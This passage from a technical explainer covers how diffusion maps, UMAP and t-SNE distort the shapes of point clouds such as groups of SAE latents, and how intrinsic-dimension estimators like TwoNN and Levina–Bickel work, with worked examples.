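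Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008), in *Manifold Learning: The Price of Normalization*, traced the failure to a feature that diffusion maps share with four other methods. All five keep neighbours as close together as possible while requiring every output coordinate to have the same variance. Giving the narrow direction of a strip its own coordinate therefore means stretching it, which pulls neighbours apart. If the strip is long enough, neighbours stay closer together when both coordinates follow its length.

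The change is abrupt. The diffusion map recovered a sheet from a grid of 81 by 41 points, where the length was just under twice the width, but collapsed the sheet almost to a curve on a grid of 81 by 39, where the length was just over twice the width. The result was similar with 3,000 randomly placed points. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that more data doesn't fix the problem for diffusion maps.

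Latent groups may often contain such strips, with the concept running along the strip and its intensity across it. For a closed loop, the width can appear even later in the coordinates. On a bracelet-shaped band with radius 1 and width 1, three pairs of waves around the loop come first, so the width is only the seventh coordinate. The first two coordinates then show a clean ring, which is convenient if the width represents only intensity. But if hue runs around the band and lightness across it, the ring leaves out lightness.

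Meila and Zhang recommend treating a horseshoe in such a plot as a warning that the method may have collapsed a dimension. A true line produces the same parabola as the strip, so checking for another dimension requires looking at the later coordinates.

Dsilva and colleagues check the coordinates one at a time, trying to predict each from all the earlier ones with a linear regression fitted separately around each point. They skip a coordinate as a harmonic if the prediction is accurate and keep it as a new direction if the error is large. On a long strip, this selects the first coordinate and the one for the width, and their eigenvalues give an estimate of the ratio of length to width. Chen and Meilă instead search over whole sets of coordinates, favouring sets whose coordinates vary in different directions around each point and penalising coordinates that oscillate quickly. Their search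 requires the researcher to supply the intrinsic dimension, which is usually one of the unknowns for a latent group.

A coordinate that survives such a selection still needs an interpretation. One that only separates a few outlying tokens from the rest is also hard to predict from earlier coordinates, so it can be mistaken for a new dimension of the concept. The studies that found the best-known shapes in latent groups offer little guidance on using Isomap or diffusion maps. Bhalla and colleagues cite both methods as related work, but they plot their groups with PCA, as Engels and colleagues did before them.

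## How does UMAP draw its picture, and why does it invent clusters and tear curves?

UMAP starts from a neighbour graph, as Isomap and diffusion maps do. It then pulls linked points together, pushes random pairs apart and plots where the points settle. This preserves little of the original distances, so a UMAP plot is a fair guide to which points were neighbours but a poor guide to how long a curve is, how wide a gap is or whether the gap exists.

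### From distances to weighted links

For each point i, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours. The program calls this number n_neighbors, and the default is 15. Let ρᵢ be the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The link from i to a neighbour j gets the weight

wᵢ→ⱼ = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, and points outside the k nearest have weight 0. The program sets the bandwidth σᵢ separately for each point, so that the point's k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 3.91 for k = 15. It then merges the weights for the two directions:

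wᵢⱼ = wᵢ→ⱼ + wⱼ→ᵢ − wᵢ→ⱼwⱼ→ᵢ

This formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Two points are linked if either is among the other's k nearest neighbors.

*UMAP* rescales distances because its theory assumes that the points cover the manifold evenly, which real data seldom do. The method lets the unit of distance vary from point to point so that the coverage counts as even. The paper acknowledges that this gives every point its own notion of distance, and that these notions may be incompatible.

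For equally spaced points on a line with k = 15, UMAP gives the two nearest neighbours weight 1, the next two 0.49, the next two 0.24, and so on, roughly halving each time. The rescaling makes these weights independent of the spacing. If the points in one half of a curve lie 100 times closer together than in the other half, σᵢ is 100 times smaller there, and the weights are the same except near the join. Length on the map therefore reflects the number of points. In a cloud of years drawn from ordinary text, a year with ten times as many tokens would take up about ten times as much of the curve. Such a map couldn't show the stretching of recent years that Modell and colleagues measured with graph distances.

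The rescaling also hides how isolated a point is. An outlier far from every other point still has a nearest neighbour, and UMAP gives the link between them a weight of 1 however long it is.

The fixed number of links has the opposite effect and can cut a curve in two. Suppose the points lie at equal steps on both sides of a gap. A point on the edge has 15 neighbours on its own side within 15 steps, so it links across only if the gap is narrower than 15 steps. On a circle, that is 5.4 degrees with 1,000 points and 0.54 degrees with 10,000. Random sampling of an evenly covered curve rarely leaves gaps this wide, but many concepts take discrete values. If a cloud holds 100 tokens for each year of a century, with the tokens of each year bunched together, the graph splits into 100 pieces, just as an Isomap graph does on a circle that an SAE has broken into segments. More text makes the problem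 worse. Averaging the tokens first, so that each year contributes one point, would link each year to the seven or eight years on either side.

### From links to a layout

On the map, UMAP turns the distance d between two points into a similarity:

v(d) = 1/(1 + a d²ᵇ)

UMAP chooses a and b by fitting v to a curve that equals 1 up to a distance set by min_dist and then decays as exp(−(d − min_dist)). *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) gives the default values as a = 1.58 and b = 0.89, which make the similarity 0.97 at a distance of 0.1, 0.39 at 1 and 0.16 at 2. A smaller min_dist setting lets neighbours pack more tightly, which makes clusters look denser without any change in the data.

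The stated aim is to make each similarity vᵢⱼ on the map match the weight wᵢⱼ in the graph. The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over all pairs:

L = −Σ [wᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log(1 − vᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls linked points together. The second pushes points apart and has nearly full weight for almost every pair, since most pairs have no link.

With 10,000 points there are about 50 million pairs, so the program samples them. In each pass, it picks the link between i and j with probability wᵢⱼ and moves the two points closer. Then, in a shortcut called negative sampling, it picks m random points (five by default) and moves i away from each of them.

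UMAP shrinks its step size to zero during the run. Islam and Fleischer show that it has to, because at the full step size a pull on two points less than 1.07 apart overshoots, so they pass each other and end up further apart than before. On a standard set of handwritten digits, neighbours ended up 0.56 apart on average with shrinking steps and 1.71 apart with constant ones. Shrinking steps also mean that UMAP can do little to correct a large mistake late in the run.

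| Setting | Default | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| n_neighbors (k) | 15 | Higher values bridge wider gaps but add links between separate parts of a curve |
| min_dist | 0.1 | Lower values pack neighbours more tightly |
| Number of random points per link (m) | 5 | Higher values strengthen the repulsion |
| Starting layout | eigenvectors of the graph | Largely decides the overall arrangement |

### The loss that UMAP really minimises

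Negative sampling was meant as a faster route to the stated loss. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what it minimises on average and found a different function:

L* = −Σ [wᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ + (m(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2n) log(1 − vᵢⱼ)]

Here n is the number of points and tᵢ is the total weight of the links at point i. The attraction is the same as in the stated loss, but the repulsion between two points without a link has weight m(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2n instead of 1. The totals are usually a little above log₂ k, so this weight is about m log₂(k)/n. For k = 15, m = 5 and n = 10,000, the repulsion is 5 × 3.91/10,000, or about 0.002, times the stated repulsion. Using the natural logarithm instead of base 2 would give a figure about 30% too low.

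Strictly, this formula describes a version of UMAP that moves both points of a repelling pair. The standard version moves only one, which halves the average repulsion again, and no loss function exactly describes its movements. Damrich and Hamprecht ran both versions and saw no qualitative difference in the maps.

The weakened repulsion changes what the program aims for. The best similarity for a pair is now

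v* = wᵢⱼ/(wᵢⱼ + m(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2n)

With 10,000 points, a link of weight 1 has a target of 0.998, a link ten times weaker has a target of 0.98, and a pair without a link has a target of 0. The target therefore depends almost entirely on whether two points are linked. To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights in a dataset of worm cells, so that each cell had its strongest link to the most distant of its neighbours. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

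The collapse is weaker in clouds with fewer points, because the repulsion factor grows as n shrinks. With 100 points, the factor is about 0.2, and the same two links have targets of 0.84 and 0.34. A map of 100 yearly averages therefore uses more of the distance information than a map of 10,000 tokens with the same settings.

The accident may also be what makes UMAP work. For 10,000 points, the total weight of repulsion is about 2,600 times that of attraction under the stated loss, but about five times under the loss UMAP actually optimizes. Damrich and Hamprecht took 1,000 points from a flat ring and found that, by the stated loss, a layout with every point infinitely far from every other scored better than UMAP's own map. They conjecture that UMAP succeeds because of the balance between attraction and repulsion, not the theory behind the weights.

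### Why a band becomes a line

The flat ring was also a test of the map itself, because the data and the map both had two dimensions and UMAP had nothing to reduce. Damrich and Hamprecht even used the original positions as the starting layout and ran the program for 10,000 passes. The ring stayed round, but its width shrank almost to nothing.

This happens because every linked pair has a target near 1, so UMAP pulls all neighbours as close together as it can. Repulsion between distant points keeps the loop open, but points across the ring's width are nearly all neighbours, so little holds them apart. The same thing happened to a type of worm cell that clearly spread in two directions in a PCA plot but appeared as a thin thread in the UMAP map.

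Like UMAP, diffusion maps can hide the width of a band, though for a different reason. A thin thread in either kind of map is therefore not evidence that the data are one-dimensional.

UMAP can distort a ring for reasons other than weakened repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht also replaced the sparse weights with the similarities of the original layout, which made that layout a perfect solution for the stated loss. UMAP still moved away from it, widening the ring and bending it into curves that were not in the data. Each point had a total weight of about 100, so the repulsion factor was about 0.5. The actual loss therefore favoured lower similarities for close pairs and higher ones for distant pairs, and the ring buckled as its distant parts moved together.

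### UMAP and the eigenvectors of its graph

By default, UMAP computes its starting layout from the eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues (apart from the constant one) keep linked points as close together as possible for a fixed spread, as the coordinates of a diffusion map do. Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors to divide a graph into groups.

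Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, argues that the rest of the program solves nearly the same problem. If v were a Gaussian, exp(−d²/2τ), the attraction in the loss would equal

Σ wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²/2τ

where yᵢ is the position of point i on the map. Spectral clustering minimises this sum too. For UMAP's own similarity, Yang sets b to 1, and the attraction becomes wᵢⱼ log(1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), which is close to a wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² as long as a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² is much smaller than 1.

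The proof does not fully support the title. In Islam and Fleischer's measurements, neighbours on finished maps were 0.39 to 0.56 apart on average, which makes a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² about 0.24 to 0.50. At these distances the approximation overstates the attraction by 12% to 23%, and by more for longer links. The repulsion also has a different form from the constraint in spectral clustering. The best reading of the result is that UMAP starts at a spectral solution and then distorts it.

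That is still useful because the total link weights are nearly equal, so the starting layout is close to a diffusion map of the same graph. If that layout leaves out the width of a long strip, the later steps, which pull neighbours together, are unlikely to restore it.

### How a poor start tangles a loop

Researchers had credited UMAP with preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), an older method of the same family. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) traced this advantage to UMAP's more informative starting layout. When they gave t-SNE a similar start, it preserved more of the large-scale structure. In their simplest test, both methods drew points from a circle as a tangle after a random start and as a circle after an informative one.

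A loop can stay tangled because a tangle adds little to the loss that UMAP minimises. Suppose a random start leads to a figure of eight. Every point is next to its true neighbours, so the attraction between neighbours has little left to correct. The only fault is at the crossing, where two distant parts of the loop overlap. The repulsion between them is weak, and the links that hold each strand together act against it. UMAP would have to move half the loop across the map to undo the crossing, and no single link pulls in that direction. If the loop breaks instead, the two ends may settle far apart with other points between them.

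An informative start could in principle impose its own shape on the map. Kobak and Berens (2019) argued in response, in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, that random starts are more likely to invent structure, since the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the random seed. In their tests, starting from PCA didn't worsen the final loss, and the large-scale arrangement survived the optimisation. This is a good reason to avoid random starts, but it also means that the map's large-scale arrangement is partly copied from the PCA plot or the eigenvectors, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

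### A torn sheet and a crushed knot

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors*, tested UMAP on two shapes with known structure, the Swiss roll and the trefoil knot. UMAP tore the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet that Isomap can flatten, into several disconnected pieces, each mostly correct inside. The trefoil is a closed curve tied in the simplest possible knot. UMAP kept it mostly connected but pulled separate strands together until some overlapped.

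Li and Zhang blame the neighbour graph and think the layout step is unlikely to be the main cause. They think the graph's links across thin regions can be too weak, and that short-circuits can join separate strands. They change the link weights before the layout begins, strengthening a link that bridges a bottleneck if its two ends share enough neighbours and nearly deleting it if they don't. With this change, the roll stayed mostly in one piece and the knot kept its shape.

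The tears and overlaps are real failures, but the diagnosis is less certain. The flat ring shows that the layout step can distort a shape on its own. The remedy also starts from a PCA layout, while UMAP starts from a spectral one by default, so some of the improvement may come from the starting layout rather than the new weights. Li and Zhang show only pictures for the two shapes. They report scores for images and text, where their method beat standard UMAP on 9 of 15 comparisons.

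A flat drawing of a trefoil knot must cross itself at least three times, and each crossing puts points that are not neighbours in the same place. A plain circle would preserve every neighbourhood and show that the data form a single closed loop, losing only how the loop is knotted in space. Li and Zhang prefer the map that looks like a trefoil, but for a group of month latents the circle would be more informative.

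### Exaggerated clusters

UMAP and t-SNE differ mainly in how strongly they favour tight clusters. In *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning*, Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) placed both methods on a single scale using a number Z, which sets the target for the total similarity on the map. In t-SNE, Z is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points. In UMAP, it is the number of pairs divided by m. For 10,000 points and m = 5, Z is 0.5 to 1 million in t-SNE and 10 million in UMAP. Linked points must move much closer together to reach the higher total, so UMAP's clusters are more compact. When Damrich and colleagues raised Z step by step on the same dataset of digits, blurred, overlapping groups separated into islands, which eventually began to merge. They recommend looking at several maps along the scale to avoid reading too much into one.

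Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a t-SNE map cannot reveal how strong the clusters in the data are. They measured strength by the silhouette score. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b(i) its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

S(i) = (b(i) − a(i))/max(a(i), b(i))

The average over all points is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when the clusters are barely distinct.

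Their theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each. For every ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a silhouette score ε times as large and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every setting. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score of 0.9 or 0.01.

The proof is short. In t-SNE, the similarity of j to i is

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₗ‖²/2σᵢ²), summed over all points l other than i

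Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of each similarity by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the new dataset gives the same similarities and the same maps. As C grows, the ratio between any two distances approaches 1, and the silhouette score falls towards 0.

"Exaggerates" is the right word, because the theorem doesn't show that t-SNE makes clusters out of nothing. The order of the distances stays the same, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, but the map loses how much the distances differ. Bergam and colleagues also note that independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores such an amount filters out the noise.

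### What carries over to UMAP

The theorem itself covers only t-SNE. For UMAP, Bergam and colleagues ran experiments:

- They made a version of a single-cell dataset with almost equal distances. UMAP drew qualitatively the same clusters as for the original, though in different positions, so the invariance isn't exact.
- They took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances very slightly. Different tiny changes led to completely different UMAP maps, as with t-SNE.
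- They added a point at the centre of a high-dimensional dataset with two clusters, where it became the nearest neighbour of most other points. A single such point could destroy the clusters in t-SNE. UMAP was less sensitive to one point, but several of them changed the shapes of its clusters considerably.
- They added distant outliers. t-SNE tended to put them at the edges of clusters, and UMAP often put them deep inside.

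Adding a constant to every distance raises d(i, j) and ρᵢ by the same amount, so the difference d(i, j) − ρᵢ and all of UMAP's weights stay exactly the same. The theorem covers a slightly different case, in which the constant is added to every squared distance. Suppose points are 1 apart on average within a cluster and 5 apart between two clusters, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.8. Adding 100 to every distance changes the averages to 101 and 105 and lowers the score to about 0.04, but UMAP builds an identical graph.

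How much this matters for latents depends on which points a researcher plots. Thousands of points can be almost equidistant only in a space with many dimensions. The reconstructions from a group of seven latents span at most seven dimensions, where no more than eight points can be exactly equidistant, so the extreme cases can't arise. Whole activation vectors are much more prone to the problem because they have thousands of entries and vary widely with context.

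PCA and UMAP can treat outliers differently. Suppose a few tokens activate a group of weekday latents for an unrelated reason and produce points far from the ring. PCA would normally show them as stray points, while UMAP could place them among the points for Tuesday.

### Can any flat picture keep the neighbours?

A better algorithm might avoid some of these faults, but some limits apply to every algorithm. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked when a picture can keep neighbours close and everything else further away. They define a picture as preserving a graph if, for some distance r, all linked points are less than r apart and all unlinked points are at least αr apart. If α = 1, linking every pair closer than r recovers the whole graph. A value below 1 allows some unlinked points to be closer together than some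 linked ones.

The difficulty appears in a star, where one central point is linked to all the others and the others are not linked to each other. The others must all lie within r of the centre and, for α = 1, at least r from each other. Only five such points fit in a flat picture. The centre of the star has the same role as the added point that ruined the t-SNE maps.

Snoeck and colleagues proved that almost all graphs have this problem somewhere. The number of dimensions needed to preserve a typical graph of n points grows in proportion to log n, even in spaces with unusual geometries. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, it is at least n/15 − 1/4, or 667 dimensions for 10,000 points. If every point has the same small number of links, fewer dimensions are needed, but the number still grows without limit, roughly as log n/log log n. Distinct clusters don't remove the problem, because the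 neighbourhoods inside them still need enough dimensions.

We can conclude little about latent groups from these results, for two reasons. First, the bound for graphs with few links is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 points with 15 links each and α = 1, the bound is 1.6 dimensions, and it doesn't rule out a flat picture until there are roughly 20 million points. Second, and more importantly, "almost all graphs" means graphs picked at random, and the neighbour graph of a smooth curve is nothing like a random graph. Snoeck and colleagues list paths and cycles among the easy exceptions. A ring of months or a line of years can be drawn faithfully in two dimensions, so if UMAP tears it, the cause is the sample, the settings or the starting layout.

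Some surfaces, such as the whole sphere of stars in the sky, cannot be drawn flat without tearing the surface or folding it over itself. UMAP can avoid this particular problem by producing layouts in three or more dimensions.

### The dispute over two-dimensional maps

Biologists have argued about such maps for longer than interpretability researchers have. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, called t-SNE and UMAP unreliable tools for exploring data. According to a summary by Bergam and colleagues, they argued that the maps of single-cell data were highly distorted and often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. Chari and Pachter also forced the cells into the outline of an elephant, which did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on their measures.

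Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that the measures were at fault. They agreed that the maps don't preserve distances, but found that t-SNE and UMAP did far better than the elephant on measures of how well a map keeps neighbours and known cell types together. They argued that the maps therefore still carry biological information.

The two sides disagree mostly about what a map is for. The reply is convincing for a biologist who wants to know whether a sample contains an unknown cell type, because that requires neighbours to stay together. But working out whether a group of latents forms a line, a ring or a bowl requires the large-scale distances, which both sides agree the maps distort. The defence of UMAP in biology therefore doesn't justify using it to infer the shape of a manifold.

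### Maps of SAE dictionaries

Interpretability researchers have mostly used UMAP to map whole dictionaries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used it to lay out decoder directions from SAEs of different sizes. In 2024, Anthropic published similar maps for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, including the area around its Golden Gate Bridge latent. Latents with related meanings appeared near each other in both sets of maps. The maps work well for browsing a dictionary too large to read as a list.

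The clusters on such maps can depend on how much a model has to compress its features, as well as on what the features mean. Prieto and colleagues drew UMAP maps of the directions that a small autoencoder learned for 10,000 words of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder was a model of superposition rather than an SAE, so they knew the true features. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. With 800 dimensions and the same text and words, the clusters were much weaker. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back.

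A map of a whole dictionary is also a poor place to look for a ring. In the circle covered by six latents, each decoder direction is similar only to the two next to it. With k = 15, each latent is therefore linked to two neighbours on the circle and 13 latents from elsewhere in the dictionary whose directions are slightly similar. Those 13 links may pull each latent towards a different region of the map, against the two links that hold the circle's order. The six could appear as one tight cluster, as a scattered set or as part of some larger topic. None of these outcomes would show whether the concept is continuous.

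Limiting the map to the group doesn't help much if the points are decoder directions, since most groups have too few latents for each to have 15 neighbours. Maps of inputs have enough points, and in a favourable case they can show a continuum. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that decodes radio signals. A clustering algorithm run on summaries of one layer's activations for each input found no convincing clusters. A UMAP map of the same summaries showed a continuous path, with the points ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This order makes the map persuasive, as it does for the rings of days and months.

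The details of the path were less stable. One way of summarising the activations gave a single path, and another gave two paths that met where the signal was weakest. When Tuononen and colleagues ran UMAP before the clustering algorithm instead of only for display, the number of clusters changed erratically with the layer and the settings, and they abandoned that approach. The same caution applies to UMAP maps of a group of SAE latents. If the colours run smoothly along a curve, nearby values of the concept have nearby reconstructions. If the curve is broken, the cause may be the model, the SAE, a value that is rare in the text, or UMAP itself.

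## How is the intrinsic dimension of a point cloud estimated?

Intrinsic-dimension estimators use the distances between points rather than a plot of the latent group, which can hide a dimension or make a narrow band look like a curve. Most of them rely on the number of neighbours growing faster with distance on a manifold with more dimensions.

### Counting neighbours

On a long line of evenly spread points, doubling the distance r doubles the number of neighbours within r of a point. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in a solid block it multiplies it by eight. In general, the number of neighbours on a d-dimensional manifold is

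N(r) ≈ ρVrᵈ

where ρ is the density of points and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula holds if the manifold is nearly flat, and the density nearly constant, within the distance r. Comparing the counts for two distances removes both ρ and V:

d ≈ log(N(r₂)/N(r₁)) / log(r₂/r₁)

For example, 12 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 50 within a distance of 2 give a d of about 2.06.

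Counts around a single point vary a lot by chance. In 1983, the physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia pooled them over all the points. Their correlation integral C(r) is the share of pairs of points less than r apart. The correlation dimension is the slope of log C(r) against log r as r shrinks towards zero.

A finite sample has no pairs at very small distances, so researchers measure the slope between two distances they choose. On an evenly covered circle of radius 1, C(r) is (2/π) arcsin(r/2). The slope is 1.002 between distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and 1.05 between 0.5 and 1. It rises to 1.58 between 1 and 2, because the straight lines between points now cut across the circle. The estimate also depends on which points are sampled, because crowded regions contribute most of the close pairs. Binnie and colleagues advise against using the correlation dimension when only the shape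 is of interest.

Counting can also fail on a curve that isn't smooth. Under the exponential similarity law for months and years, distance grows with the square root of the separation along the ordering. Doubling r then covers four times as much of the curve, so the estimate is 2 instead of 1.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

In 2004 the statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel replaced the two distances with the exact positions of the k nearest neighbours. Let rⱼ be the distance from a point p to its j-th nearest neighbour. If the density is constant near p, the k − 1 neighbours closer than rₖ lie at random in a ball of radius rₖ. Each has a probability of (t/rₖ)ᵈ of lying within a distance t. Setting t = rₖ exp(−s) turns this probability into exp(−ds), so the logarithm of rₖ divided by a neighbour's distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate is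 the inverse of the average logarithm:

d̂(p) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(rₖ/rⱼ) ]⁻¹, summed over j from 1 to k − 1

With k = 10, the estimate from a single point has a standard deviation of about 40% of d, so Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points.

David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani found a fault in this last step in 2005. The average logarithm is an unbiased estimate of 1/d, but its inverse is too large on average, by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). The factor is 2 for k = 3, 1.125 for k = 10 and 1.01 for k = 100. Averaging over more points doesn't help, because every point has the same bias. Their correction is to average the values of 1/d̂(p) first and invert the result afterwards, which amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the local estimates:

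d̂ = [ (1/n) Σ 1/d̂(p) ]⁻¹, summed over all n points

Binnie and colleagues compared the ordinary and harmonic means on 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere. With few neighbours, the ordinary mean was very inaccurate and the harmonic mean worked best. Small neighbourhoods are desirable because the manifold is closer to flat inside them.

### TwoNN and a calculation by hand

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours.

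The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has volume Vr₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume V(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). If the density is constant, these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. For two such draws, the probability that the second is more than x times the first is 1/(1 + x). The shell's volume divided by the ball's is μᵈ − 1, so

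P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ, for m ≥ 1

This is a Pareto law with exponent d, and it does not depend on the density of the points. On a curve, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a surface a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand do.

Under this law, log μ has a mean of 1/d, which leads to the estimate

d̂ = n / Σ log μᵢ

This is also the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 2 and the corrected average. Suppose five points have the following ratios:

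| Ratio μ | log μ |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 1.3 | 0.262 |
| 1.6 | 0.470 |
| 2.2 | 0.788 |
| 4.0 | 1.386 |
| Sum | 3.00 |

The estimate is 5/3.00, or about 1.7. With only five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 3.4, so the points could come from a curve, a surface or a solid. Leaving out the ratio of 4.0 raises the estimate to 2.5. With 1,000 points, the interval would shrink to about 6% on either side of the estimate, or slightly more because nearby points share neighbours.

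Facco and colleagues calculate the estimate differently. Taking logarithms of the Pareto law gives

−log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ

where F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ. They plot the left side against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is d. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few extreme values can tilt the line. For the five points, a fit without the largest ratio gives 2.0. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) defines TwoNN as the average of −log(1 − F(μ))/log μ instead, and this gives 2.1. The versions converge in large samples, but on small groups two programs that both claim to run TwoNN can disagree.

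The line fit gave an estimated dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to remove the edges.

### Estimates at several scales

A cloud can have different dimensions at different scales. Suppose the years lie on a helix with one turn per decade. Neighbourhoods smaller than the gap between turns contain only part of a single strand, so the estimate is 1. Larger neighbourhoods contain several adjacent strands, which together cover the surface of a cylinder, so the estimate rises towards 2. Noise has the opposite effect, raising the estimate at the smallest scales.

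TwoNN measures dimension at the scale of the distance to each point's second-nearest neighbour, which depends on the sample size. Facco and colleagues increase this distance by drawing smaller and smaller random subsamples, in which neighbours are further apart. They tested this on 50,000 points from a flat two-dimensional sheet, with slight noise in 20 other directions. In the full sample, the noise pushed the estimate well above 2. The estimate levelled off at 2 with subsamples of around 1,000 points, and fell towards 1 with very few points.

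Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, keep all the points and use more distant neighbours. Their estimator, Gride, works with the ratio of the distances to any two chosen neighbours, such as the m-th and the 2m-th. For μ = r₂ₘ/rₘ, the probability density is

f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵐ⁻¹ / (B(m, m) μ⁽²ᵐ⁻¹⁾ᵈ⁺¹)

where B(m, m) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With m = 1, this is the Pareto law again. For larger m, a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. A rough version is easy to do by hand, since a ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume and μᵈ is therefore close to 2. If the 16th neighbour is typically 0.10 away and the 32nd is 0.20 away, d is about 1. If the 32nd is only 0.14 away, d is about 2.

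Repeating the estimate for m = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives a curve of dimension against scale. A plateau, where the estimate hardly changes over a wide range of scales, means that neighbourhoods at those scales look like flat space of the same dimension. The plateau usually lies above the scale of the noise and below the scale at which the manifold bends.

The estimate can have more than one plateau. A ring-shaped band of radius 1 and width 0.05, with very little noise, has a plateau at 2 for scales well below 0.05 and another at 1 for scales between the width and the radius. Both values are correct, and choosing between them requires knowing whether position across the band is meaningful. The estimate can also have no plateau if the noise is nearly as large as the bends, because small neighbourhoods then contain mostly noise and large ones are no longer flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025),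 in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call this the noise–curvature dilemma.

### What variance measures instead

Two other common measures of dimension come from PCA. One is the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio, which avoids a cut-off:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. PR equals m when the variance is spread equally over m components and is less than m when it is spread unequally over them.

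Both measures describe how much of the flat space around it a manifold takes up, so they are closer to its linear dimension than to its intrinsic dimension:

| Shape, evenly covered | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop with exponential similarity (σ = 1) | 1 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat strip, three times as long as wide | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |

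The loop's harmonics raise its participation ratio, which could suggest a concept with five independent variables. The strip's width, by contrast, adds so little variance that both measures come out near 1. The participation ratio can therefore overstate or understate how many degrees of freedom a concept has.

Local PCA applies the same idea to small neighbourhoods, where a curved manifold is nearly flat. It runs PCA on each point's nearest neighbours, counts the large eigenvalues and averages the counts. The result depends heavily on the rule for deciding which eigenvalues are large. Binnie and colleagues compared eight such rules on 5,000 points with 80 neighbours each. The estimates ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 for a ten-dimensional sphere, and from 0.7 to 6.5 for a one-dimensional spiral in 13-dimensional space. The estimate also can't exceed the number of neighbours, because k neighbours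 produce at most k nonzero eigenvalues.

### How far off the estimates are

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran eight estimators on 18 manifolds of known dimension, with 100 random samples of each. They gave local PCA a common rule, which counts every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest. For spheres with 500 points and no noise, the average estimates were:

| True dimension | TwoNN | Levina–Bickel | Local PCA |
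|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.78 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 9.17 | 8.25 | 10.10 |
| 20 | 15.90 | 13.54 | 19.76 |

Distance-based methods become less accurate as the dimension rises, because points in a high-dimensional space have close neighbours only if the sample is enormous. Small samples are less of a problem in low dimensions. Binnie and colleagues found that 625 to 1,250 points were often enough for TwoNN on manifolds with fewer than six dimensions, while local PCA and the Levina–Bickel estimator needed 2,500 to 5,000 to do as well.

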